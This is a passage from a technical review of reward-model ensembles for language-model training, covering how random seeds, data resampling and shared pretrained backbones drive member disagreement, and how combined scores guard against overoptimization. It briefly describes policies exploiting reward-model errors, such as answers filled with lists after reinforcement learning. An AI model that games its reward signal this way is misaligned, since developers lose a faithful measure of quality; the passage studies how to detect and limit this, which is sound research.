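When training also changes the backbone, the loss has many minima, and the randomly initialized reward head influences which one a member reaches because its coefficients determine how the first training steps change the backbone. Training pushes the backbone to increase a feature in preferred responses if the head's initial coefficient on that feature is positive, and to decrease it if the coefficient is negative. Members also differ because they see the comparisons in different orders.

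Gleave and Irving fine-tuned the whole network for each member and expected the members' parameters to differ in every layer. But they varied the head's seed and the double-or-nothing weights together, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed.

Jain and Bates separated the two sources for image and text classifiers. They drew ten sets of random data weights and trained ten networks with different seeds on each set, for a grid of 100. For ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, they used a four-by-four grid. They also trained an ordinary ensemble on the unweighted data for comparison.

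Their measure of disagreement uses entropy, which is highest when a prediction is evenly divided between the possible answers and zero when it is certain. Let p(D, s) be the prediction of a network trained on resampled dataset D with seed s, H(·) the entropy, and avg an average. The total disagreement splits into two parts:

data part = H(avg over D and s of p) − avg over D of H(avg over s of p)

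seed part = avg over D of [H(avg over s of p) − avg over s of H(p)].

For example, suppose two reward models trained on one resample predict that people will prefer response A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, while two trained on another predict 0.7 and 0.3. The averages for the two resamples are 0.7 and 0.5, and the overall average is 0.6. The data part is 0.030 bits and the seed part is 0.133 bits. The seed part is larger because predictions differ by 0.4 within each resample, while the two resamples' averages differ by only 0.2.

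For each task, Jain and Bates plotted the data part against the seed part for every test item and fitted a straight line through the origin. A slope of 0.5 means the data part was typically half the seed part. The last column of the table shows the data's approximate share of the total, calculated from the slope.

| Task | Method | Training items | Slope | Data's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | Network trained from scratch | 50,000 | 0.21 | 17% |
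| ImageNet (images) | Network trained from scratch | 1.28 million | 0.50 | 33% |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | Small network on frozen pretrained features | 900 | 0.55 | 35% |
| AG News (article topics) | Fine-tuned TinyBERT, a small language model | 120,000 | 0.42 | 30% |

Seeds contributed more than data in all four tasks, including the two that used pretrained models, so sharing a pretrained backbone doesn't necessarily make seed variation negligible. The skin-lesion result is consistent with the argument about frozen backbones because the trained part was a two-layer network, whose loss can have several minima. With a penalized linear head, seeds would have contributed nothing.

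The slopes probably overstate the data's contribution somewhat. Averaging over ten seeds leaves about a tenth of the seed variance in each dataset's average, where it looks like an effect of the data. If the seeds act independently on each dataset, this adds roughly 0.1 to a slope from a ten-by-ten grid and 0.25 to one from a four-by-four grid. Without it, the slopes would be about 0.11 for CIFAR-10, 0.25 for ImageNet, 0.45 for the skin lesions and 0.32 for the news articles.

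The fine-tuned TinyBERT is the closest of these to a typical reward model. If a reward model had the same slope of 0.42, bootstrapping would increase the variance among members by 42% and the standard deviation by 19%. Going by the ratios for simple averages, 90% subsamples would increase the standard deviation by only about 2%, and a five-way disjoint split would increase it by about 76%. The smaller datasets in a disjoint split would probably also make the seeds matter more.

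These figures are only a rough guide, because none of the four tasks involved preference comparisons. Preference labels are probably noisier than news-topic labels, which should increase data variation. TinyBERT has 14.5 million parameters, far fewer than most reward models, and it is unclear how size affects the ratio. Jain and Bates used Dirichlet weights, which keep every training item. Methods that remove items could change both parts.

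### Small datasets and the error that averaging leaves

Data variation can dominate seed variation when the training set is small. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* reports an experiment with small networks that predicted a numerical property of proteins. One group of 50 networks trained on identical data. A second group of 50 trained on the same inputs, but each network had its own simulated target values with fresh noise. Only the seeds differed within the first group, so the extra variance in the second group measured the effect of noise in the targets.

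With fewer than 5,000 training points, data noise caused most of the variance, and it still had a substantial effect with much larger datasets. On four other simulated datasets, the method's own estimates of the data's share of the variance ranged from 37% to 48%. The 5,000 threshold is specific to this task and to networks with only 90 hidden units, so developers can't use it to decide how many preference comparisons are enough. However, a reward model can have plenty of data overall but very little on a particular subject, where the variance due to data could be much larger than average.

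In the protein experiment, data variance also fell more slowly than statistical theory predicts, closer to 1/√N than to 1/N, where N is the number of training points. If reward models behaved the same way, training each member on a fifth of the data would multiply the data variance by about 2.2 instead of five. The disagreement in a disjoint split would then need a smaller correction than it would for a simple average.

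The data can cause most of an ensemble's error even when the seeds cause most of the disagreement. When all members train on the same dataset, data variance is part of the shared error in Afrin and Shihab's formula. Averaging cannot reduce that error, and it does not show up as disagreement. Suppose the seed variance is 1 and the data variance is 0.42, roughly matching the TinyBERT slope. The average of five members then has a variance of 0.42 + 1/5 = 0.62, and the data account for 68% of it. This is the best argument for resampling, even if resampling adds little to the total spread.

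### Disagreement hidden by a shared backbone

Changing the fine-tuning seed or resampling the preference data cannot show how the reward would change with a different pretrained model. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues measured this by pretraining the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Each run used different random initial weights and a different sample of the same pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for every task and size.

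All 25 models performed similarly on ordinary test comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But they often chose differently in best-of-n sampling. The table shows how often two of the largest models picked the same summary.

| Summaries to choose from | Same pretrained backbone | Differently pretrained backbones | By chance |
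|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

Given two summaries, reward models with the same backbone disagreed about which was better 14% of the time, compared with 22% for models with different backbones. Sharing a backbone therefore reduced disagreement by about a third. Across three model sizes and two tasks, summarization and dialogue, the reduction ranged from 26% to 49%. All the models for a task used the same preference data, so these figures don't show how much of the lost disagreement resampling could restore.

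The scores of the chosen summaries show a similar gap. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choice an average score of 2.88. Other models with the same backbone gave the chosen summaries 2.63, and models with different backbones gave them 2.35. The drop in score was less than half as large when the other models shared the backbone.

Eisenstein and colleagues apply this point to an earlier experiment by Bai and colleagues, who trained two reward models on disjoint parts of a preference dataset and used one to check a policy trained with the other. Because the backbones of both models were trained on the same text, the check may have missed some overoptimization.

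Varying the pretraining also improved the ensemble's choices. With the largest summarization models and best-of-64 sampling, a single model's choices beat the policy's ordinary output 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for five models that shared a backbone and 90.0% for five with different backbones. Pretraining several large models is too expensive for most developers, but they could fine-tune existing models from different families.

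Even differently pretrained members made some of the same mistakes. After reinforcement learning against the dialogue ensemble, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy was producing outputs far from the training data, where all the members generalized wrongly in the same direction.

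### Testing a reward model ensemble

No published experiment on language reward models appears to have measured how much disagreement resampling the data adds beyond changing the random seed. *RewardUQ* tests frozen backbones and several kinds of fine-tuning, but gives every ensemble member the same data. A developer who wants to know the effect of splitting therefore has to measure it.

A developer can separate the main causes of disagreement by training four ensembles from the same backbone. The example below uses invented variances and assumes 10,000 comparisons with double-or-nothing weights, so each resample contains about 5,000 distinct comparisons. For each test comparison, the developer calculates how much the score difference between the two responses varies across members, measured as a variance, then averages these variances over the test set.

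| Ensemble | Training data | Seeds | Average variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | All 10,000 comparisons for every member | Different | 0.10 |
| Resampled | A different resample for each member | Different | 0.20 |
| Resampled with one seed | A different resample for each member | Same | 0.13 |
| Size-matched control | One resample shared by all members | Different | 0.14 |

Giving the members different data adds 0.06 to the variance, measured against the size-matched control. The control's members all share the same data, but its variance is still 0.14 because training on half as many comparisons makes the result depend more on the seed. A developer who omitted the control and compared only the first two rows would attribute an increase of 0.10 to different data, overestimating its effect by two-thirds.

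The ensemble with one seed has a variance of 0.13. Of this, 0.06 comes from the data alone and 0.07 from the data and seed acting together, because changing the data can send training towards a different minimum even when the starting values are identical. The resampled ensemble has a variance of 0.20, and the additional 0.07 comes from the seed alone.

*Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* describes a way to reduce the combined effect. The method saves each network late in training and repeats only the last part, typically 30%, with newly simulated targets. The network is then likely to stay near the same minimum, so the change in its predictions mainly reflects the data. The method is for regression, but a reward model developer could try restarting from a late checkpoint with resampled comparisons. This would understate the effect of the data if the member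 had already done most of its learning before the checkpoint.

The size-matched control should use one of the resampled members' own datasets, with the same example weights, so that it matches both the number of comparisons and any repetition. For a five-way disjoint split of 10,000 comparisons, every control member would train on the same 2,000. The result may depend on which part the developer chooses, so the control is worth repeating with another part if there is enough compute.

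Training runs with the same seed can still produce different models. Melikidze and colleagues fine-tuned a language model five times with one seed and found that its average benchmark score had a standard deviation of 0.004, about the same as the 0.003 they found across five different seeds. They attribute the variation to causes such as rounding on multiple processors. A developer can measure this variation by training one member twice with the same data and seed.

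With five members each, the four ensembles need 18 reward models instead of 20, because one model can belong to all three ensembles that use resamples. Leaving out the one-seed ensemble reduces the total to 14 and still gives an estimate of data variation. The estimates will be rough with only five members per ensemble. One unusual member can affect its ensemble's variance on every test comparison, so a larger test set cannot make up for the small number of members. Repeating the experiment with new resamples and seeds shows how stable the result is.

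The test set should include both ordinary responses and responses selected by best-of-n sampling, because reward models that perform equally well on ordinary comparisons can disagree strongly about selected responses. Ranking the test comparisons by variance in each ensemble, full-data and resampled, is also useful. If the two rankings are nearly identical, resampling has mostly increased the size of the disagreement, and the developer could flag almost the same comparisons by lowering the threshold for the full-data ensemble.

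## Whether the added disagreement points to real errors

Whether resampling makes disagreement larger where the ensemble is wrong depends on which errors the members share and where their separate errors are largest.

### Shared errors cancel out

Write member k's score for a response as

s_k = q + c + u_k,

where q is the response's true quality, and c and u_k are again the shared and separate parts of the member's error. With ū as the average of the separate errors, subtracting the members' average score s̄ leaves

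s_k − s̄ = u_k − ū.

The shared error c has cancelled, so no measure based on differences between the members' scores can detect it. Afrin and Shihab prove that no other measure based on the scores can detect it either, because adding any amount h to the true quality q and subtracting it from c leaves every score the same.

A preference for length that runs through all the data is an error of this kind. Suppose each of 10,000 comparisons pairs a long response with an equally good short one, and annotators chose the long one 65% of the time. The true score difference is zero, but a model fitted to these labels scores the long response higher by ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62. In a five-way disjoint split, the long response wins close to 65% of the 2,000 comparisons in each part, so the members' score differences have a standard deviation of only about 0.05. Under the bootstrap it is about 0.02. All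 five members overrate long responses by about 0.62 and hardly disagree, and their scores would be the same if long responses really were better.

Methods that rely on uncertainty can miss errors that annotators and ensemble members share. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures disagreement both within an ensemble and among annotators, and assumes that some function of this uncertainty bounds the size of the reward's error. If nearly all annotators favoured long responses, both kinds of disagreement would be small and the error would still be large.

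Ensemble members can share substantial error even when they come from different model families. Afrin and Shihab tested panels of judge models from three families and found that averaging four judges reduced the error variance about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would. This corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.56 between the judges' errors. But they measured the errors against another learned judge, so some of the apparent shared error may be that judge's own.

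### Wrong labels in one group of prompts

Splitting the data can expose wrong labels that are confined to a group of related prompts. Suppose a processing mistake reversed the labels of all 20 comparisons about tax law, and response A to a new tax question is truly one point better than response B. Members that were not trained on the 20 comparisons generalize from other subjects and score A one point above B, while members that were trained on them score A one point below B.

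If all five members train on all the data, they make the same mistake and show no disagreement. If the developer divides the data into five parts and keeps the tax-law prompts together, four members predict a difference of 1 and the fifth predicts −1. The average, 0.6, favours the right response, and the standard deviation of 0.89 is a clear warning. The table compares schemes in which each member's data includes either the whole group of prompts or none of it.

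| Scheme | Average number of members misled | Chance that most are misled | Chance that all are misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 90% subsamples | 4.5 | 99% | 59% |
| Bootstrap | 3.2 | 74% | 10% |
| Double-or-nothing | 2.5 | 50% | 3% |
| Five-way disjoint split | 1 | 0% | 0% |

The disjoint split does best in this example because the labels are wrong. If the 20 labels were right and taught something that the other subjects don't, one member would be right and four would be wrong, but the disagreement would be the same. The developer can't assume that the majority is correct, and should have someone check the tax-law labels. Splitting by individual comparison wouldn't produce this disagreement, because each part would probably receive several of the reversed labels.

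Disagreement can be useless for finding mistakes even when the ensemble members share no error. Suppose their errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance on every response. The spread of their scores is then statistically independent of the error in their average, so a response with high disagreement is no more likely to be wrong than any other. A resampling scheme that increased the variance equally on every response would therefore not help find errors. To help, it has to add more disagreement where the average is less reliable.

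### Gleave and Irving's experiment

Gleave and Irving tested this directly on language reward models, using the double-or-nothing ensembles described earlier. They trained the models on 92,858 comparisons of automatically written summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on 50,719 more and on 2,284 comparisons of news summaries, which served as unfamiliar material. The backbones had 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

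They first used disagreement to choose which comparisons to label, a technique known as active learning. At each step, the algorithm sampled 16 comparisons at random and selected for labeling the one on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most. With up to 4,096 labels, the 417-million-parameter model was not significantly more accurate than when trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Two other methods also failed to beat random choice. One picked the comparisons whose predicted preference was closest to 50%, and the other followed the predictions of a randomly chosen member.

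The failure may have occurred because disagreement is a poor guide to error, because the selection rule used disagreement badly, or because the comparisons were all about equally informative. To test the first possibility, Gleave and Irving needed the true probability of each preference, which a single human label can't provide. They therefore trained a reward model on the full human dataset and used it as an oracle, treating its predicted probabilities as the truth. They drew new labels at random from these probabilities and trained ensembles on a subset of the relabelled data. They measured the error on each comparison as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's, which is zero when the two are equal.

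The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, the highest value in the experiment. A value of 1 would mean that ranking the comparisons by disagreement gave the same order as ranking them by error. Larger backbones did modestly better.

Gleave and Irving also trained ensembles without resampling. The resampled ensembles had a slightly higher average correlation, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped, and ensemble size mattered more. Resampling may still have an effect, but any effect was too small for this experiment to establish.

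A correlation of 0.36 is better than it sounds, because even a very uncertain prediction can be right by luck. Suppose each error is normally distributed, with a standard deviation that varies lognormally across comparisons and is within a factor of 1.65 of the median for about two-thirds of them. Ranking the comparisons by the exact standard deviation would give a rank correlation of only about 0.46 with the size of the error. Estimating it from the spread of 42 members would give about 0.44, and from three members, 0.29. The pattern is similar to Gleave and Irving's, which suggests that larger ensembles did better partly because they measured the spread more precisely. But these figures depend on the assumed factor of 1.65, and nobody knows the right value for Gleave and Irving's data.

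The disagreement measure may also have raised the correlation. Predicted probabilities react less to a change in scores when they are near 0 or 1. If the score difference has a standard deviation of 0.4 across ensemble members, the predicted probability has a standard deviation of about 0.10 near 50% but only 0.04 near 90%. A given error in the score difference also produces a smaller KL divergence near 90%. Disagreement and error would therefore both be larger on close comparisons even if the scores were equally uncertain on all comparisons. A single reward model can already identify close comparisons, so this part of the correlation is no reason to build an ensemble.

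### Is the shared backbone to blame?

Gleave and Irving suspect that the shared backbone creates a trade-off. Staying close to one pretrained model lets a member learn from few labels, but also leads the members to make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that differently pretrained members choose better responses, which supports this explanation. Gleave and Irving could not test it in their experiment because none of their ensembles combined different backbones.

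Their design leaves two other questions open. The double-or-nothing weights varied each member's data but also halved it, and the experiment had no control with datasets of the same size. The smaller datasets may have added noise to every prediction and hidden a benefit from the data variation. The oracle was also trained on the same human labels, which might favor longer responses, for example. Any such preference in the oracle counted as true quality, so the test excluded some of the shared errors that disagreement cannot reveal. The correlation could be lower against a better standard of quality.

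Extrapolating from their results, they also suggest that thousands of members might be enough. The calculation with normally distributed errors is less encouraging, because increasing the ensemble from 42 members to an unlimited number raises the correlation only from 0.44 to 0.46.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) offers more direct evidence about shared pretraining. It examines whether the rate at which models agree can predict their accuracy on unfamiliar data without labels. This works only if models that become less accurate also agree less. The researchers fine-tuned many copies of the same pretrained model and varied one thing at a time: the head's random starting values, the data order, or the data itself. To vary the data, they trained each copy on its own random 10%. The table shows the average percentage error of the resulting performance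 estimates.

| What varied | Corrupted images | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Data order | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Data subsets | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

Copies trained on different subsets agreed too often on unfamiliar data for how far their accuracy had fallen, so they shared many mistakes. Networks trained from scratch did not have this problem, whichever source of variation the researchers used. This supports Gleave and Irving's explanation. However, members of a reward model ensemble usually already have different random heads, and the experiment did not test whether adding data subsets has any further benefit. It also measured agreement over whole datasets, so it can't show whether disagreement identifies individual errors.

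Disagreement can track error well near the training data and still fail to track it farther away. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested five models, trained with different seeds, that predict how an environment will change. The rank correlation between their disagreement and their error was 0.678 for behaviour close to the training data but 0.027 for random behaviour. Combining disagreement with a measure of closeness to the training data ranked the errors better than disagreement alone. These were not reward models, but a policy under optimization also tends to move away from the data its reward model was trained on.

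### Uneven evidence and the best case for resampling

Dwaracherla and colleagues give the strongest theoretical argument for resampling. They analyze the same linear ensembles as before, but with some of the original labels noisier than others. The ensembles use random anchors, added label noise as a stand-in for resampling, or both. With the right settings and enough members, an ensemble that uses both still reproduces the correct uncertainty exactly.

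Their theorem limits how close an ensemble with anchors alone can come, even with the best settings that keep its average prediction correct. The expected KL divergence between the correct distribution of the coefficients and the ensemble's distribution is at least

½ Σ_i ln[(1 + Tγ̄) / (1 + Tγ_i)].

Here T is the number of training items, γ_i is the signal-to-noise ratio in direction i of the feature space, and γ̄ is the average of these ratios. A high γ_i means a typical item provides a lot of information about that direction. The bound is zero when all the ratios are equal and grows as they differ more.

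The bound arises because anchors alone produce a variance proportional to the square of the correct one. Suppose there are 100 items and two coefficients, each with a variance of 1 before any data arrive, and the signal-to-noise ratios are 1 and 0.01. The correct variances after training are about 0.01 and 0.5. The same anchor scale applies to both coefficients, and the best compromise gives variances of 0.005, half the correct value, and 12.9, 26 times the correct value. The bound for this example is 1.29.

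Randomly weighting the training items avoids the problem, and the developer doesn't need to know how noisy each label is. In linear regression, changing an item's weight moves the coefficients roughly in proportion to how badly its label fits. Noisy labels fit worse, so reweighting them causes more variation.

The classification experiments described earlier agree with the theorem, since resampling improved joint predictions when some labels were noisier than others. With uneven noise in the image dataset, weights that kept 90% of the images also improved predictions for single images. On the synthetic tasks, resampling helped even without uneven noise when the researchers had to use the same settings for every task. This matters for reward models because a developer rarely knows the correct uncertainty, so can't tune the settings to match it.

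Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested how well ensembles guide decisions, using a bandit problem in which an agent repeatedly chose one of four actions. The noise in the reward depended on the action. At each step, the agent drew one member from an infinitely large ensemble and took the action that member rated highest. Ensembles with neither anchors nor resampling lost the most reward compared with always taking the best action. Anchors greatly reduced the loss, and adding resampling reduced it further. But the models were linear, and the agent, like Bootstrapped DQN, could correct its mistakes by trying an action again.

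They use these results to answer Nixon and colleagues, who had found no benefit from bootstrapping deep networks. They argue that the earlier work used small ensembles and tasks with little label noise, and evaluated only single predictions, not joint ones. Their own experiments support the points about noise and joint predictions well. The point about ensemble size is less useful to a reward model developer, who will probably train ten members at most.

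### Do preference labels meet the condition?

Preference data almost certainly provide stronger evidence in some areas than in others. Gleave and Irving found that label noise varied greatly between comparisons and was often large enough to obscure the uncertainty due to missing data. Uneven coverage can also make the signal-to-noise ratios differ, and most preference datasets contain far more comparisons on some subjects than on others.

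Label noise also differs between datasets. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a program that flagged probable labelling errors in 3.6% of items in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. These rates are estimates, and a rate near 50% may partly mean that the program could not predict the labels. Still, a developer who combines UltraFeedback with HH-RLHF is probably mixing fairly clean labels with very noisy ones.

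Uneven label noise does not guarantee that resampling will help. In Gleave and Irving's experiment, the oracle's labels were noisier on close comparisons than on clear ones, yet resampling barely improved the correlation between disagreement and error. This result is compatible with that of Dwaracherla and colleagues, who found most of the benefit in joint predictions, because Gleave and Irving did not measure joint predictions and their ensembles had no anchors. Resampling may give a better estimate of how much the members should disagree overall and still do little to identify which comparisons are wrong.

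The type of noise matters too. Simulated annotators that follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities, like one of those in B-Pref, give labels that average out to the true preference. Random mistakes make preferences look weaker than they are and, as *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out, produce labels that no reward function can explain. For example, if people prefer response A 90% of the time and a quarter of the labels are reversed at random, only 70% of the labels favor A. The share is about the same in every large resample, so the ensemble members agree on the wrong figure. *CleanRM* (2026) notes that the error rate for each item generally can't be estimated from noisy labels alone, and its method uses a small number of correct labels to estimate it.

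### Reward models that choose each other's data

Some recent methods let reward models select training data for each other instead of splitting the data at random. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained two 3-billion-parameter reward models. Each model selected the 70% or 80% of comparisons in every batch with the lowest loss, meaning those whose labels best matched its own predictions, and the other model trained on them. The method also ordered the comparisons from easy to hard in each epoch. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a common test for reward models, after training on HH-RLHF with some labels deliberately reversed.

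| Method | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| One model that filters its own data | 71.2 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| One model, easy-to-hard order, no filtering | 73.7 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| Two models that filter for each other, no special order | 75.1 | 74.1 | 72.3 |
| Full method | 77.6 | 76.2 | 74.4 |

Filtering by a second model worked better than filtering by the model's own loss, which tends to preserve the model's mistakes. But much of the improvement came from the order of the data, because one model with no filtering gained about seven points from it. An ensemble of two independently trained models scored only 68.8, so averaging does not explain the result.

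The second model's advantage in finding wrong labels was modest. With 40% of labels reversed, Zhang and colleagues looked at the 40% of comparisons with the highest loss. Under their method, 83% of these had reversed labels, compared with 78% for an ordinary reward model.

Random reversals are also easy to filter out because they follow no pattern that both models could learn. But filtering can make a shared error worse. In the length example, where annotators chose the long response in 65% of comparisons, both models would have the highest loss on labels that favour the short response. If the models discarded 20% of the data, all of it with these labels, the long response would be the chosen one in 81% of the remaining comparisons, and the models' unjustified preference for it would grow from 0.62 to about 1.47.

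*TREND* (2025) applies a similar method to simulated robots, using three reward models that differ in their starting weights and data order. These models could reinforce a shared error in the same way. Neither paper tests whether disagreement identifies errors after training, and Zhang and colleagues use only one of their two models to train the policy.

### Checking disagreement against error

No later experiment appears to have repeated Gleave and Irving's comparison of resampled and full-data ensembles on language reward models. *RewardUQ* provides a score for how well uncertainty matches error, which a developer could use to compare a resampled ensemble with a size-matched control. Each response gets a range of plausible rewards, and a prediction counts as confident when the ranges of the two responses don't overlap. The score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident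 wrong ones.

The developer should also check whether disagreement predicts error among comparisons with similar average predictions, such as those between 60% and 70%. If it doesn't, the ensemble is only identifying close comparisons, which a single model can do.

Both checks need a trustworthy measure of quality. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in this measure is indistinguishable from an error shared by all the members. The noise raises the apparent error without changing the disagreement, so disagreement seems less informative than it is. Using two measures with independent errors solves the problem. The developer calculates the ensemble's errors against each measure, and the noise cancels in the covariance between the two sets of errors. Such a pair is hard to find for open-ended responses. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned judges from different model families and found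 that the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

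## Using split-trained reward models when optimizing a policy

Reward models trained on different data can help a developer optimize a policy in two ways. The developer can combine all the models' scores into one reward, or train the policy against some of them and hold out another to check the result.

### Combining the members' scores

Coste and colleagues trained all five reward models in their ensemble on the full data. They combined the models' scores by taking the mean, taking the minimum, or subtracting a variance penalty (λ times the variance) from the mean. In best-of-n sampling, a λ of 0.5 worked best.

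Splitting the data affects the mean least, because averaging recovers much of the accuracy that each member loses. Afrin and Shihab bound the effect of the remaining error in best-of-n sampling. If the combined reward's error has variance v across responses and no extreme tails, the reward of the best of K responses overstates its true quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, apart from any offset common to all responses to the prompt. For 256 responses, this limit is 3.3 standard deviations of the error. Counting only the error due to limited data, and treating each member as a simple average, the limit is about 10% higher for the mean of five bootstrap members than for a full-data model. The mean of a five-way disjoint split has the same limit as the full-data model, but a single member of that split has a limit 2.2 times as high.

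*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives another reason to average the reward models. It proves that if a learned reward is close to the true reward on the original policy's responses, the gain from optimizing the learned reward carries over to the true reward. Averaging brings the learned reward closer to the true one by cancelling errors the models don't share.

The minimum depends much more on the split. The expected minimum of five independent draws from a normal distribution lies 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so a wider spread among members lowers the minimum further. The variance penalty is even more sensitive because it grows with the square of that spread. For simple averages, the variance caused by differences in training data is about 45 times as large in a five-way disjoint split as in 90% subsamples, and the standard deviation is 6.7 times as large.

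A penalty that lowers every response's score by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. The split matters when some responses' scores are more uncertain than others. Suppose response A has a mean score of 2.0 and a sampling variance of 0.04, while response B has a mean of 2.3 and a sampling variance of 0.25. Ranking by the mean puts B first under every scheme. The table shows the average result of the other two rules with five members, assuming all the variation comes from the data.

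| Scheme | Minimum, A | Minimum, B | Variance penalty (λ = 0.5), A | Variance penalty (λ = 0.5), B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% subsamples | 1.92 | 2.11 | 2.00 | 2.29 |
| Bootstrap | 1.77 | 1.72 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Five-way disjoint split | 1.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 1.68 |

With 90% subsamples, B still scores higher under both the minimum and the variance penalty. With a disjoint split, A scores much higher under both. With the bootstrap, A scores slightly higher under the minimum, but B scores higher under the variance penalty. A developer who changes the split but keeps the same λ therefore changes how cautious the policy will be.

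Seed variation brings the schemes' variances closer together. If seeds add a variance of 0.05 to response A under every scheme, its total variance is 0.054 with 90% subsamples and 0.25 with the disjoint split, a ratio of about 4.6 instead of 45. The developer should therefore tune λ on the actual ensemble instead of relying on the theoretical ratio. Copying λ from another ensemble is also risky. Banerjee and colleagues trained an ensemble whose score variances ranged from 3 to 14 even though all the heads saw the same data, so a λ of 0.5 would subtract between 1.5 and 7 points there.

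Taking the minimum also becomes more pessimistic as the number of members grows. Going from five bootstrap members to ten moves the expected minimum from 1.16 to 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, a third further. In a disjoint split, the same change also halves each member's data, so the expected minimum moves from 2.6 to 4.9 full-data standard deviations below the mean.

### One misled member

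A disjoint split can confine a labelling fault to one member, whose effect then depends on which of the three rules combines the scores. Suppose four members score a good answer 1 and a bad answer 0, while the fifth was trained on reversed labels and scores them the opposite way. The mean is 0.8 for the good answer and 0.2 for the bad one. The variance penalty with λ = 0.5 gives 0.7 and 0.1. The minimum is 0 for both, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

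Taking the minimum discards the misled member's high score for the bad answer, but it also means that member's low score alone can rule out the good one. The first effect is valuable during optimization because optimization pushes the policy toward responses that some model overrates. If all five members had trained on the reversed labels, every rule would have chosen the bad answer.

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. If s_k is member k's score and J the number of members, the combined reward is

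−β ln[(1/J) Σ_k exp(−s_k/β)],

where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the result is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so λ should be 1/(2β).

This gives the developer a starting value for λ, but only if the variance correctly measures uncertainty. For a split-trained ensemble, the developer would first have to rescale the variance. The normal approximation can also fail when one member disagrees with all the others. For the good answer above, with scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0 and a β of 0.1, the full formula gives 0.16, while the variance penalty gives −0.2, which is lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as a default, because a few members are not enough to estimate the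 shape of the distribution. With a disjoint split, the developer can at least check how often the penalized reward falls below the lowest score.

### A variance penalty with 90% subsamples

Houliston and colleagues used a split-trained ensemble to make direct preference optimization (DPO) more cautious. DPO trains the policy on preference comparisons without using a separate reward model. It defines the reward of a response y as

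β ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives the response and π_ref(y) is the probability under the original model. It then applies the Bradley–Terry loss to these implicit rewards. The loss produces the largest updates where the policy most contradicts the label, so a wrong label can do a lot of damage. Houliston and colleagues wanted to weaken the updates on uncertain comparisons.

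An ensemble of five GPT-2 reward models, each trained on a 90% subsample of Anthropic's dialogue data, predicted 66% of test preferences correctly. The members' predicted probabilities had a mean standard deviation of only 0.039. If all of this variation came from differences in the training subsamples, a bootstrap ensemble might have had a standard deviation of about 0.12, since bootstrapping a simple average gives about three times the standard deviation of 90% subsampling.

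The first penalty subtracts each response's uncertainty from its reward. In the DPO loss, the penalty appears only as the difference between the uncertainties of the preferred and rejected responses, which can be close to zero. In one example conversation, the two responses had score uncertainties of 0.249 and 0.246. If uncertainty were measured on predicted probabilities instead, it would cancel completely, because the two probabilities in a comparison add up to one and so always have the same standard deviation.

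The second penalty avoids this by multiplying each response's implicit reward by e^(u/τ), where u is the response's uncertainty and τ sets the penalty's strength. Houliston and colleagues chose τ so that a response with average uncertainty got a multiplier of 1.1, 1.3 or 1.5. Choosing τ this way is useful for any split-trained ensemble because τ adjusts to the size of the disagreement. With an average uncertainty of 0.039 and a multiplier of 1.3, τ is 0.15. If a different split made every uncertainty 6.7 times as large, τ would grow by the same factor, leaving the penalty unchanged.

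They applied these penalties to a policy with 355 million parameters. The table gives the average reward of responses to 500 test prompts and to the 50 prompts whose original responses had the most uncertain scores. The rows with a penalty use the middle strength, 30%.

| Responses | All 500 prompts | 50 most uncertain prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people in the dataset | 0.306 | −0.350 |
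| Ordinary DPO | −0.001 | −0.271 |
| DPO with subtraction | 0.021 | −0.292 |
| DPO with multiplication | 0.099 | −0.083 |

The standard errors are between 0.01 and 0.02, so multiplication clearly raised the reward and subtraction hardly changed it. But the scores appear to come from the same ensemble used to compute the penalties, so a higher score may partly reflect that ensemble's errors. The experiment also had no full-data ensemble for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether subsampling helped.

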